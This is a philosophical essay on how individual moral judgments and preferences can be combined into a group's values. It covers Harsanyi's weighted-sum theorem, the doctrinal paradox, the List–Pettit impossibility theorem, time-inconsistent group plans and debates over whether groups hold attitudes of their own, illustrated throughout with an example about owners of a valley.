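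Yudkowsky would have the AI act where the idealized wishes agree, taking into account how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. This requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and he doesn't explain how to do that. He also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity into one specific future. If Ben's and Chloe's objections to the dam survived idealization, they would therefore count for more than equally strong support for building it. Where the idealized wishes are unpredictable or fail to converge, the AI should leave options open. Adler's rule offers no advice on what to do when two options are noncomparable.

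Adler's rule is supposed to yield the moral facts, whereas Yudkowsky writes that a coherent extrapolated volition "has no moral authority" and that he would feel free to disagree with it. He concedes that, even after idealization, 80% of people might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Under the Unanimity Rule, a single dissenting adviser would stop this disenfranchisement from counting as a moral improvement.

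### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed how much a group can do with strengths of preference, which he derived from people's attitudes to gambles. If a person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, we can give each outcome a number such that the person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. For example, suppose we set Chloe aside and add a mixed plan, with a small dam and some farms above the waterline. Ana gives the dam 10, the mixed plan 7 and farmland 0. The 7 means that she is indifferent between the mixed plan for certain and a 70% chance of the dam with a 30% chance of farmland. Ben's numbers put the three options in the opposite order.

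| | Dam | Mixed plan | Farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 14 | 10 |

Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed, finite population. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the expected utility axioms, and that the group's ranking does too. It also assumes that if everyone ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the group, and the group ranks it strictly higher if any member does. Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with a positive weight for each member.

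With equal weights, the mixed plan comes first. Ana would put the dam first and Ben would put farmland first, so neither holds the group's ranking, although it depends entirely on theirs. A coin toss between the dam and farmland is worth 5 to each owner and the mixed plan is worth 7, so both prefer the mixed plan, and the conditions require the group to prefer it too. Since the group's ranking satisfies the axioms, it can't put the mixed plan last.

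The theorem doesn't imply that the weights are equal. The mixed plan stays first as long as each owner has less than 70% of the total weight. Equal weights also don't mean much until somebody has matched the two owners' scales, because Ana's attitudes to gambles fit the numbers 30, 21 and 0 just as well as 10, 7 and 0. With the larger numbers, the unweighted sum would put the dam first with 30, against 28 for the mixed plan.

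Harsanyi was mainly interested in people's well-being rather than their moral views, and he took the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, which earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken for granted. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the numbers he added up describe how people rank gambles, which need not match how good the outcomes are for them. For example, the mixed plan might be worth only 4 to each owner, even though they rate it at 7 because they hate to risk the worst outcome. Adding up the benefits would then put the mixed plan last, with a total of 8 against 10 for each alternative.

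Greaves replies that there may be no "real" 4 that would make the 7 wrong. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one exact quantity, so Harsanyi was making a vague idea precise rather than confusing two precise ones. Her reply fits moral rankings at least as well. If, as Adler suspects, ordinary moral talk contains no exact amounts of moral betterness, then numbers based on gambles can't get those amounts wrong. But she sets aside comparisons between people, so her reply doesn't settle whether Ana's dam should count as 10 or 30.

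In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection, to the axioms for the group's ranking. The dam and farmland both score 10, so by those axioms a coin toss between them also scores 10, and the group must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Ana her dam. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. One answer is that "the dam after a fair toss" and "the dam because Ana got her way" are different states, and the owners may rank the first higher. This answer is natural when the inputs are moral rankings, since those cover fairness. But, as with the polite guest and the cake, axioms applied to very finely described outcomes rule out very little. Another answer defends the axioms by pointing out that once the coin has landed on the dam, the owners again face a choice between the dam and a toss, so if they preferred tossing they would have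 to toss again. Diamond's supporters can reply that a second toss is unnecessary because Ben has already had his chance.

The unanimity condition also has a weakness when members disagree about facts. Suppose the owners can sign a lease that leads to a dam if a survey finds rock and to farmland if it finds clay. Ana is 90% sure of rock and Ben is 90% sure of clay. The lease is worth 9 to each, so both prefer it to the mixed plan, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the ground. Greaves mentions a related argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's factual beliefs don't deserve the deference their tastes do. Groups that want to use Harsanyi's theorem should probably agree on probabilities first.

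### Choosing who counts and by what rule

These results don't establish which conditions a group should accept. Arrow called his own conditions value judgments. Yudkowsky, who hoped to keep programmers from imposing their morals on everyone else, admitted that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make the same point against AI designers who hope to avoid moral theory by combining many people's views. The designers still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule to use. Baum and Slavkovik argue that these are moral decisions, and that combining people's views only moves the moral problem to where it is harder to see.

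The valley example shows this. If two valley families who shared Ben's ranking were each given a vote, the cycle would vanish and farmland would beat both alternatives. If those votes went instead to two people from the towns downstream who shared Ana's ranking, the dam would beat both. People could even dispute whether everyone should have an equal say. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that people's backgrounds sometimes give their views a special claim, and that some decisions belong to one person, such as whether their own phone should block images they think immoral. The valley families might make similar claims about the flooding of their houses.

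This makes aggregation circular if the owners believe that they ought to do whatever a fair combination of their views recommends, and that only their combined views can determine what is fair. They would need a rule for combining their views about rules, then another rule for that, and so on. Stopping at a rule that selects itself doesn't help, because too many rules do. For example, the rule of copying Ana selects itself if Ana approves of being copied. Yudkowsky wanted his first procedure to be able to replace itself with a better one, but he accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results.

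The circle disappears if the rule comes from somewhere else. The owners might hold, as a moral truth rather than a result of voting, that each of them deserves an equal say. Adler gets equal weights from his account of what moral facts are. On that account the advisers' preferences make up the facts, so no adviser can be a better judge of them than the rest. If the preferences were only evidence of the facts, some advisers might deserve more weight. Adler leaves open whether the advisers are all persons, all humans or the members of one society. On this approach, aggregation needs at least one premise that it can't supply, and its conclusions are no better supported than that premise.

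To have a morality as a group in the descriptive sense, the owners need only a rule that they actually use. They don't have to justify it, just as Ana can hold moral views that she has never justified. But then their morality depends on the rule as well as on their three rankings, as with the council's charter.

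## Theorems on combining moral judgments and plans

Courts and committees often have to answer several yes-or-no questions when some of the answers follow from others. Law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1986) raised a problem this creates for courts with several judges. The judges can vote on each legal issue and apply the law to the majority's answers, or they can vote directly on the outcome of the case. The two methods sometimes give opposite results, which Kornhauser and Sager call the doctrinal paradox.

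The paradox arose in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), when the United States Supreme Court considered whether a man convicted of murder should get a new trial. The jury had heard a confession that he made in prison to an informant, who had offered to protect him from other inmates. He was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and its use was not harmless. Five of the nine justices thought it was coerced, and five thought its use was not harmless, but only four thought both. If the Court had counted each justice's own view of the whole case, he would have lost by five votes to four. He got a new trial because Justice Anthony Kennedy, who did not think the confession was coerced, accepted the majority's finding that it was and voted for a new trial.

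### Moral premises and moral conclusions

The same thing can happen to the owners of the valley. Suppose they agree that a dam would wrong the families who live there if and only if the families have a right to stay and the towns' needs would not override such a right. Ana thinks that the families have a right but that the towns' needs override it. Chloe thinks nobody has a right to live in the valley, though if anyone did, a shortage of power downstream wouldn't override it. (She still opposes the dam, but for the sake of the animals and plants.)

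| | The families have a right to stay | The towns' needs would not override such a right | The dam would wrong the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each owner's answers are consistent. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call the general problem the discursive dilemma because it can arise wherever people reason together about connected questions.

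In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly faced a version with one premise about values and one about facts when it debated whether the legislature should have two chambers or one. In *Collective Wisdom*, List describes the debate, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster. The case for two chambers was that a stable regime was desirable and that a second chamber would stabilise it. The reactionaries agreed that it would, but they wanted the regime to fall. The radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. Only the moderates accepted both premises. The three groups were about equal in size, so each premise had a majority, but the Assembly voted directly on the second chamber and rejected it. Elster thinks that votes on the premises might have led to the opposite result if everybody had voted honestly.

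In these cases somebody accepts the conclusion, whereas in the shepherd's case each condition for paying her has majority support among the owners, but none of them thinks they owe her anything. List and Pettit's own example has the same structure as the shepherd's case. Workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They think they should if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable.

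Bigger majorities don't remove the problem. If ten people each reject a different one of ten conditions, every condition passes nine to one, but nobody supports the conclusion.

### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They call a set of judgments complete if it includes a verdict on every proposition under discussion, consistent if it never includes both a proposition and its negation, and deductively closed if it includes everything under discussion that follows from it. They then set four conditions for an aggregation rule:

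- It accepts every combination of members' judgments in which each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- The group's judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- It treats members alike, so swapping two members' judgments makes no difference to the group's.
- It treats propositions alike, so if exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither. List and Pettit call this systematicity.

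No rule meets all four if the group has at least two members and must judge two separate propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

The dam case proves this for three people. Two owners accept that the families have a right to stay, two accept that the towns' needs would not override it, and two accept that the dam would not wrong the families. Since the rule treats members alike and propositions alike, the group must accept all three judgments or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to judge that the dam would wrong the families. That implies the families have a right to stay, which the group has not accepted. With an even number of members, a tied vote causes a contradiction, because the rule must treat a proposition and its negation the same way.

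Systematicity is the condition to doubt, and List and Pettit admit that it is the more controversial one. It prevents a group from inferring a conclusion from premises it has accepted, which is how Ben reached his own verdict. The theorem therefore leaves room for consistent group moral judgments, but to reach them, a group that counts its members equally must sometimes answer a question by considering more than how many members say yes to it. Its view on that question can then differ from the views of most or all of its members. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a view belongs to the group as an agent.

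Allowing unequal treatment of members doesn't help much. *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments* (List 2007) describes a later theorem that replaces equal treatment with the requirement that the group keep any set of judgments all its members share. The only rules that satisfy this requirement, systematicity and the remaining conditions are those that always copy one particular member. Arrow's theorem follows from a version of this result for propositions of the form "x is better than y".

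### Choosing what to give up

The owners could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion and take no view as a group on the premises. They could accept only what all of them accept, or always adopt Ben's judgments. Grossi and Pigozzi's *Judgment Aggregation* also lists rules based on distance. One picks the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest disagreements with the members' own, counted across all members and questions. These rules give the following results in the owners' two cases.

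| Rule | Would the dam wrong the families? | Do the owners owe the shepherd a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion | No | No |
| Require unanimity | No verdict | No |
| Fewest disagreements | Three-way tie | No |
| Copy Ben | Yes | No |

The tie over the dam is between the three owners' own sets of judgments, so the distance rule amounts to advice to copy somebody.

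A group can also require a large majority for any judgment. List showed that the group's judgments will be consistent if the required share is more than (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of questions. The shepherd's case has four questions, so the share must be more than three-quarters. If fewer than a quarter of the members dissent from each of the group's four judgments, at least one member dissents from none of them. That member's views are consistent, so the group's are too. But the group may then fail to draw obvious conclusions. If three of five members each reject a different condition and the other two accept everything, each condition passes with 80% support. But 40% accept the payment and 60% reject it, so the group has no view on whether to pay.

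Most of the debate is about whether to vote on premises or conclusions. Pettit favours premises. He thinks a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has committed to principles that require the decision, and only if members have had a fair chance to contest those principles.

Kornhauser and Sager, in *The Many as One*, reply that people don't always reach moral verdicts by reasoning from principles. They imagine a group deciding whether to relax a restrictive abortion law. A third of the members oppose the change. Another third support it because they think the law violates gender equality, and the last third because they think it violates women's autonomy. Neither group of supporters accepts the other's principle. If the whole group voted on each principle, it would reject both and keep the law, although two-thirds of the members think the law is unjust. Supporters of the change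 may also be surer that the law is unjust than they are of any principle that explains why. I find it hard to call that irrational, since people often test principles against their verdicts on cases.

A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record how confident people are. Someone who is 60% sure of each of three independent conditions can reasonably vote yes on each, but should be only about 22% sure that all three hold. If every member were in this position, a vote on the conditions would commit the group to a payment that every member thinks the group probably doesn't owe.

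List uses Condorcet's jury theorem to argue the other side. If each member independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. Suppose members are right about each of two premises 65% of the time, and both premises are true. Each member then has only about a 42% chance of reaching the true conclusion, so a large group will almost certainly miss it by voting on the conclusion and almost certainly reach it by voting on the premises. By the same reasoning, many independent votes at 60% confidence can be strong evidence for a condition, even though one such vote is weak evidence. But the argument works only if moral premises are true or false independently of what the members think, which not everyone accepts, and if members make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all learned their morals in the same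 church.

Voting on premises also gives people a reason to lie. Ana could pretend to think that the families have no right to stay, and so block the verdict that the dam would wrong them. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest that judges should discuss which method suits the case and then hold a "metavote" on which to use. They would consider, for example, whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more. This could work for judges who care about method. But if Ana and Chloe care only about the verdict on the dam, they will choose to vote on the conclusion, and the metavote will in effect be a vote on the dam.

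### What discussion would have to change

The owners might avoid all this if they talked first and changed their minds. The simplest way would be for each to defer to the majority on each question. But then every owner would hold the group's inconsistent beliefs, namely that the families have a right to stay, that the towns' needs don't override that right, and that the dam wouldn't wrong the families.

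List considered procedures that take everyone's judgments before a discussion and return everyone's judgments after it. He required a procedure to accept any rational judgments and return rational ones. If members already agree on everything, it must leave their judgments unchanged. Each member's earlier views must affect their later views in at least one case. Finally, people must revise their judgments one proposition at a time, so that what Ana ends up thinking about the families' right depends only on what everyone thought about that right before. List proved that, for suitably connected questions, nobody ever changes their mind under the only procedure that meets these conditions.

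The proof reuses the theorem about copying one member. Any procedure that turns the owners' old views into Ana's new ones is formally an aggregation rule, so it must always copy the same person. If it copied Ben, Ana's earlier views would never matter. So it copies Ana, and she keeps her views.

Since people do change their minds in discussion, List concludes that they must take several propositions into account at once. The change need not be large or produce agreement. Suppose Chloe comes to think that the towns' needs would override a right to stay if there were one. She still thinks that the families have no such right and that the dam wouldn't wrong them. But now we can line up the owners by how seriously they take the families' claim. Ben thinks it is decisive, Ana thinks it is real but outweighed, and Chloe thinks it doesn't exist. On every question, the people who say yes are all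 at one end of the line. The majority now holds that the families have a right, that the towns' needs override it and that the dam wouldn't wrong them, which is Ana's view. When an odd number of people can be lined up this way, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, so its judgments are as consistent as that person's.

List calls this shared understanding of what a dispute is about "meta-agreement". He and three colleagues looked for it in deliberative polls, in which between 150 and 350 randomly chosen people discussed a policy question. After the discussions, participants' rankings of the policies came closer to fitting a single line. This is encouraging, but the evidence concerns rankings of policies, not linked moral judgments. Revising several judgments together also allows manipulation. If the owners settle the questions one at a time by majority and accept whatever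 follows from their earlier answers, whoever decides which question comes first can change the verdict on the dam.

### Agreement for different reasons

The shepherd's case looks alarming mainly because the council overrules a unanimous verdict. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that unanimity deserves less deference than economists usually give it. He calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference for different reasons. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

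The lease that depends on a survey of the ground is another example. Ana expects it to lead to her dam and Ben expects it to lead to his farmland, so the difference in their beliefs cancels out the difference in their values.

In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered groups that combine their members' beliefs separately from their values, then choose the option that scores best. They proved that, under some further mild conditions, such a procedure can always respect unanimous preferences between acts only if one member is a dictator. In the lease example, averaging Ana's and Ben's values gives 5 for the dam, 5 for farmland and 7 for the mixed plan. The lease leads to either the dam or farmland, so it is worth 5 to the group whatever the group believes about the ground. The group therefore chooses the mixed plan, although both owners prefer the lease. To choose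 the lease, it would have to favour one owner heavily. Even if it adopted Ana's beliefs completely, it would have to give her values more than three-quarters of the weight.

Mongin would let the group overrule Ana and Ben. He argues that anyone who ranks options for a group needs a reason for the ranking, and that people's preferences are not in themselves reasons. The reasons have to come from the members, and here the members' reasons conflict. Ana and Ben can each defend their preference rationally, and the problem lies only in how their reasons are distributed between them.

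Mongin (2008) extends this diagnosis to yes-or-no judgments. He weakened the requirement that a group judge each proposition separately and still proved that the group must have a dictator, so he blames the requirement that the group accept whatever all its members accept. On this view, the council may reasonably tell the shepherd's three opponents that they have no common case against her.

However, the lease differs from the payment because Ana and Ben's confident predictions about the ground cannot both be right, so at least one of them would give up the lease if they learned the truth. The three objections to the payment could all be right, and any one of them would be enough for the owners to owe nothing. A majority rejects each objection, but it would be odd to be very sure that all three are wrong. So spurious unanimity is a good reason to ignore agreement that rests on conflicting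 beliefs, but a weaker reason to ignore agreement that people reach for different but compatible reasons.

### Plans that reverse

A group can also be inconsistent over time even when none of its members is. Suppose Ana and Chloe run a relief fund that can do 10 units of good in one year or 14 units in two years. Each multiplies the value of a benefit by her own discount factor for every year of delay. Ana's is 0.3, because she thinks present suffering is much more urgent, and Chloe's is 0.9. The fund gives their evaluations equal weight.

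| | 10 in one year | 14 in two years | A year later: 10 now | A year later: 14 in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1.26 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Chloe | 9 | 11.34 | 10 | 12.6 |
| Average | 6 | 6.3 | 10 | 8.4 |

At first, the fund prefers to wait for the 14 units, but a year later it prefers to take the 10, even though Ana wanted the 10 and Chloe the 14 all along. The fund reverses because Ana discounts distant benefits so steeply that Chloe's evaluations dominate the average, whereas their evaluations of an immediate benefit count equally.

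Giving the fund its own discount factor, such as 0.6, would prevent reversals, but the fund would sometimes reject what both members want. For example, a change of plan might add 3 units of good now, take away 12 next year and add 10 the year after. Ana and Chloe would each count this as a gain of 0.3, Ana mostly because of the 3 units now and Chloe mostly because of the 10 units later. With a factor of 0.6, the change is a loss of 0.6, so the fund would reject it.

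Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this problem is general. They assumed that every member evaluates the same stream of benefits by adding up discounted values, and that the group has a smooth numerical evaluation of streams. If the members' discount factors all differ, a group evaluation that is consistent over time and respects unanimous preferences must match one member's. Majority voting also fails, because it can produce cycles between plans whenever no majority shares a discount factor.

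The theorem depends on the unanimity condition, and the members' agreement in the example is arguably spurious, since Ana likes the early gain and Chloe the late one. Someone who follows Mongin could accept the factor of 0.6 and overrule them both. The problem also disappears if all members have the same discount factor. Anyone who thinks it is a moral mistake to discount later benefits will therefore take the theorem to be about groups with members who make that mistake.

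Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Sixty subjects each made 38 choices between sets of payments to three people. The experimenters assigned the discount factors, and each subject's own earnings depended on somebody else's choices. In one choice, an immediate benefit paid 105 each to two recipients with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, while a later, larger benefit paid them 32 and 144. In another, both benefits came one period later, so the earlier one paid 21 and 95 and the later one paid 6 and 130. The third recipient got 80 in every case. The earlier benefit had the larger total payment in the first choice and the smaller total in the second, and more than a third of subjects switched from the earlier benefit to the later one.

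Across all choices of this kind, 75% of subjects showed a present bias, meaning they sometimes chose the earlier benefit when it was immediate but the later one when both were delayed. Only one of the 60 subjects was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

Subjects in the experiment saw amounts that the experimenters had already discounted, and nobody had to wait for anything, so anyone who picked the larger total each time would show a present bias. The results are good evidence that people add up others' interests in roughly the way that produces reversals, but much weaker evidence that real groups with moral disagreements reverse their plans, because each subject chose alone and no recipient had a moral view to defend.

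A group can average its members' evaluations without reversing its plans. The relief fund changes course because it returns to equal weights every year. When it made its plan, a benefit due in one year counted three times as much for Chloe as for Ana. If the fund kept that ratio after the year passed, it would value the 14 units at 10.5 and stick to the plan. But Ana would then have only a quarter of the say, and a year later a tenth. She could reasonably object that she never agreed to lose influence for being impatient.

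The fund could instead sign a binding contract for the later project while both options are still a year away. Jackson and Yariv suggest that groups may need commitment devices of this kind. This is a problem for the argument for flexibility. The fund has an end state to aim at each year, but that end state changes, and keeping its options open lets the fund abandon the previous year's plan.

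## Arguments from cases: can a value belong to a group and to no member?

When the relief fund drops its two-year plan, Ana and Chloe can each truthfully say they never changed their minds. It is harder to say whether the fund changed its mind, because it isn't obvious that a fund has views at all. Theorems don't settle this, so philosophers have mostly argued by describing groups and asking whether we should say the group itself holds a view.

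### Views that no member holds

Anthony Quinton distinguished two sorts of statement about groups. "The French middle class is thrifty" describes the people in the group, while "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" describes how its members are related and isn't true of any one of them. As Broncano-Berrocal explains in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, Quinton took statements about a group's mental states to be of the first sort. He allowed that a statement about a group could be true because of its most influential members. So on his view a church can condemn usury when only its bishops do, but not when none of its members do.

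The simplest version of this view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* sets out, is that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks a group can believe something without most of its members believing it, and that all the members can believe something without the group believing it. She imagines a Food Committee and a Library Committee with the same members, all of whom think the faculty drinks too much coffee. The Food Committee holds this view as a committee, but Gilbert thinks the Library Committee, which speaks only on library matters, has no view about coffee. Quinton's defenders can reply that the Library Committee does hold the view, but that voicing it is outside the committee's role.

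Gilbert also thinks that a group can believe something that none of its members believes. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Gilbert gives the example of people who discuss a poem and settle on an interpretation that some of them, perhaps all, may privately doubt. The interpretation is the group's because the members have made a joint commitment. Each has openly shown that they are ready to let it stand as the group's view, and everyone knows that the others have too. From then on they must act, as far as they can, like a single body that holds it.

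Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank the dam above the farmland or the farmland above the dam, but jointly accept that the two would be equally good in order to get a lease signed. If Ben then tells a reporter that farmland is better, without adding that he speaks only for himself, Ana and Chloe have grounds to complain, because he can't cancel their joint commitment alone.

The philosopher Reza Lahroodi describes a case involving a moral view that people might really hold. A church's administrative committee maintains that gay marriage is wrong and that openly gay people should have no vote in church affairs. Most of the committee's members privately disagree but go along with the church's position under pressure. Broncano-Berrocal uses the case to show how a group's working norms can make its position differ from its members' opinions.

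Peter French looked for a company's aims in its organisation rather than in a commitment among its members. A corporation's internal decision structure, as he called it, consists of a chart of who decides what and rules, including the company's basic policies, for recognising which decisions count as its own. Suppose the owners found a company with a policy of protecting the river. Its hired directors vote to leave a wild strip along the bank, but only because that is the cheapest option. On French's view, the company still acted to protect the river, because the decision came through the proper channels and carried out its policy. Vuko Andrić, in a paper in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), cites French for the idea that groups with their own decision procedures resemble individual persons in important ways.

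Christian List and Philip Pettit require more of a group than a chart and a policy. It must have beliefs and goals, act on them, and be reasonably consistent. A majority vote on each question can't guarantee consistency, as the discursive dilemma shows, so the group has to compare new judgments with its earlier ones and resolve any conflict. Suppose the owners' council accepted one condition for paying the shepherd in each of the last three years, and now all three owners vote against the payment. The council could overrule that vote or withdraw one of its earlier rulings. List and Pettit describe a procedure in which members identify the possible corrections and vote on which to make. A group that works this way responds to its own record as well as to its members' views on the current question.

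### Three kinds of attitude

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of attitude in mind. List distinguishes aggregate attitudes, which summarise members' attitudes, from common attitudes and from the corporate attitudes of organised groups. A group has a common attitude if every member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this, and so on.

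The two committees have the same members, so they must have the same aggregate attitude to coffee, but their corporate attitudes can differ. So one person could say that the Library Committee thinks the faculty drinks too much coffee, another could deny it, and both could be right.

A group can also seem to have a common attitude that its members don't actually hold. List calls this a falsely attributed common attitude. An example is the owners who each privately saw nothing wrong with selling land to outsiders but expected the others to be shocked. He also cites a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other whites supported segregation. A rule that rests on such a mistake may collapse as soon as a few people publicly admit what they think. The council's verdict on the shepherd is less vulnerable, because all three owners already know that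 none of them agrees with it, and the council can pay her anyway.

Gilbert's cases are harder to classify. List thinks the views she ascribes to "plural subjects" are closest to corporate attitudes. But he thinks common attitudes can explain how two people coordinate when they go for a walk together, so he sees no need to suppose that a new subject comes into existence each time. List's disagreement with Quinton is also about more than definitions, since Quinton's position implies that there are no corporate attitudes and List thinks there are.

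### Can members' intentions do all the work?

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that people act together and tries to explain it without group agents. If the owners build a fence, several people contribute to one event, and that event needs no agent besides them. Their shared intention to build it consists of each owner's intention that they build it together, following the same plan. In organisations, people also act in roles. When the treasurer signs a cheque, this counts as the council's payment because the people involved intend to treat it as one. Ludwig thinks these people's intentions explain everything that an intention of the council's own could explain.

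As Kang (2015) presents their view in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, List and Pettit answer that very different combinations of members' attitudes can produce the same group attitude. In the council's case, three owners can answer yes or no to three conditions in 512 ways. In 64 of these, each condition gets a majority of yes answers, so the council decides to pay. In six of the 64, no owner thinks that payment is due. The shepherd's lawyer can predict a payment, or complain if none arrives, without knowing which of the 64 combinations occurred.

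Kang points out that this shows only that talk of the council's views is useful, not that the council has views in its own right. Ludwig could agree that such talk is useful. But his reduction doesn't commit him to Quinton's view. The treasurer pays because the owners intend to follow their charter, not because any of them believes they owe the money. Even if members' intentions explain everything, the members are still acting together on a moral verdict that each of them rejects, though Ludwig would refuse to call it the council's own.

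### The tobacco company

Jennifer Lackey's main objection to accounts like Gilbert's, in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, concerns the tobacco company Philip Morris. Suppose everyone in the company knows that smoking causes lung cancer, and privately thinks this gives the company a reason to believe it should put warning labels on its cigarettes. Because of the money and lawsuits at stake, nobody would accept this as the company's reason. On a joint acceptance account, a group has only the reasons that its members accept, or would accept, on its behalf, so the company has no reason to believe it should warn anyone. Lackey thinks it clearly has one, since that is why people hold it responsible. If the members accepted only a few small studies in which no smoker happened to fall ill, the account would even imply that the company has a justified belief that smoking is safe.

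Her case is strong against joint acceptance as a theory of which reasons a group has, but weaker against it as a theory of what a group values, because people also have reasons that they refuse to acknowledge. A man who won't open his doctor's letters has a reason to change his diet, whether or not he accepts it. If everyone at Philip Morris commits the company to putting profit above health, the company may simply hold that bad value.

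The theory has more trouble with a company that announces good values and ignores them. Lackey argues that an account of group belief must distinguish a group that reports its belief from one that lies. Broncano-Berrocal illustrates this with a dress code committee that, in front of a menacing guard, assures a naked king that his clothes are suitable for dinner. All the members accept the statement on the committee's behalf, but it is a lie. Similarly, a company's directors might jointly accept that customers' health comes first and then put something else first in every decision. A natural test of a group's values is how it acts. If the church committee actually denies gay members a vote, its value is more than a slogan, even if most of its members dislike the policy.

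Lackey doesn't think we should simply add up members' beliefs instead. She imagines 99 prison guards who know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them justifiedly believe that only Alan is, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. All the guards believe that somebody is planning to escape, but for each prisoner, 66 believe that it isn't him. If the group believes whatever most of its members do, it believes that somebody is planning to escape and that none of the three is. Lackey therefore holds that a group's belief is justified only if enough relevant members justifiedly believe it and their grounds fit together.

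The owners' grounds for refusing the shepherd are compatible, since all three objections could be right at once. So by Lackey's standard, if each owner is justified, the group can justifiedly believe that the owners owe her nothing. The council can't justifiedly believe the opposite, because no member does. But this objection is only about how well the council's verdict is supported, and people hold many poorly supported moral views.

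Lackey also uses a requirement of this kind to say when a group has a belief at all, and Broncano-Berrocal has a good counterexample to that use. Three students measure the angles of a triangle. One finds that each is 60 degrees, another gets 61 because he misreads the scale, and the third gets 62 from a faulty protractor. They all conclude that the triangle is equilateral. Their grounds conflict, but it would be odd to deny that the group believes the triangle is equilateral. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that intuitions about cases can't decide between theories by themselves, because changing the details of a case often changes the intuition.

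### A dilemma for List and Pettit

Kang argues that List and Pettit can't get a group agent out of an aggregation rule. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. List and Pettit treat a group's attitudes as a function of its members' attitudes. Under majority voting, for example, the group believes something if and only if most members do.
2. For the group to believe something is for all its members to come to accept it, even grudgingly.
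3. Members often refuse to, as when people march against the result of a vote. So the function doesn't hold in general.
4. It does hold if the members share a commitment to accept whatever the rule returns, and they keep that commitment.
5. But then every member accepts the result, believes that the others accept it, and so on. That is a common attitude, which doesn't require a group agent.

List and Pettit can reject the claim that a group's belief consists in its members' acceptance. On their account, something counts as a corporate belief because of its role in guiding the group. If the council resolves that it owes the shepherd money, and its officers act on the resolution, the resolution guides the council as a belief would, even if the owners never accept it. If they all did accept it, the view could be both common and corporate. Kang's argument is more effective against anyone who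 thinks that a rule alone can give a group beliefs, since a result that nobody acts on does not guide the group.

### Are group agents irrational?

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the theorems but draws a different conclusion from them. People regularly attribute intentions to courts, boards and legislatures. The theorems imply that these intentions can't all be rational, in the sense of fitting the group's beliefs, and also follow from members' attitudes by a rule. List and Pettit keep the assumption that the intentions are rational and conclude that some don't follow from any such rule.

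Flanagan thinks this overlooks how we find out what a group intends. A person has private knowledge of their own intentions and can tell us what they are. A group can't speak for itself, and its spokesperson has no such private knowledge of what it intends. We therefore have to work out the group's intention from its members' attitudes, which requires a rule. So all the group intentions we identify follow a rule, and some of them must be irrational.

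The way people talk about courts supports this. They say a court decided a case if most of the judges voted for the outcome, even when the published reasons show that the majority's beliefs don't support that outcome. In a 1949 case, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Flanagan still expects groups to be minimally rational. When majority preferences form a cycle, as the owners' do over the valley, people hesitate to say the group prefers anything.

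Flanagan's claim that we need the members' attitudes to identify a group's intention is doubtful. We can tell what cats want from their behaviour, without testimony. If the council had paid every displaced shepherd for thirty years, someone who had never seen its minutes could learn a lot about its values from those payments. Flanagan would reply that a group can't behave on its own part any more than it can speak, and he thinks behaviour is too imprecise to reveal a decision such as banning the sale of a drug. He may be right about single decisions, but a group's values usually show over many decisions.

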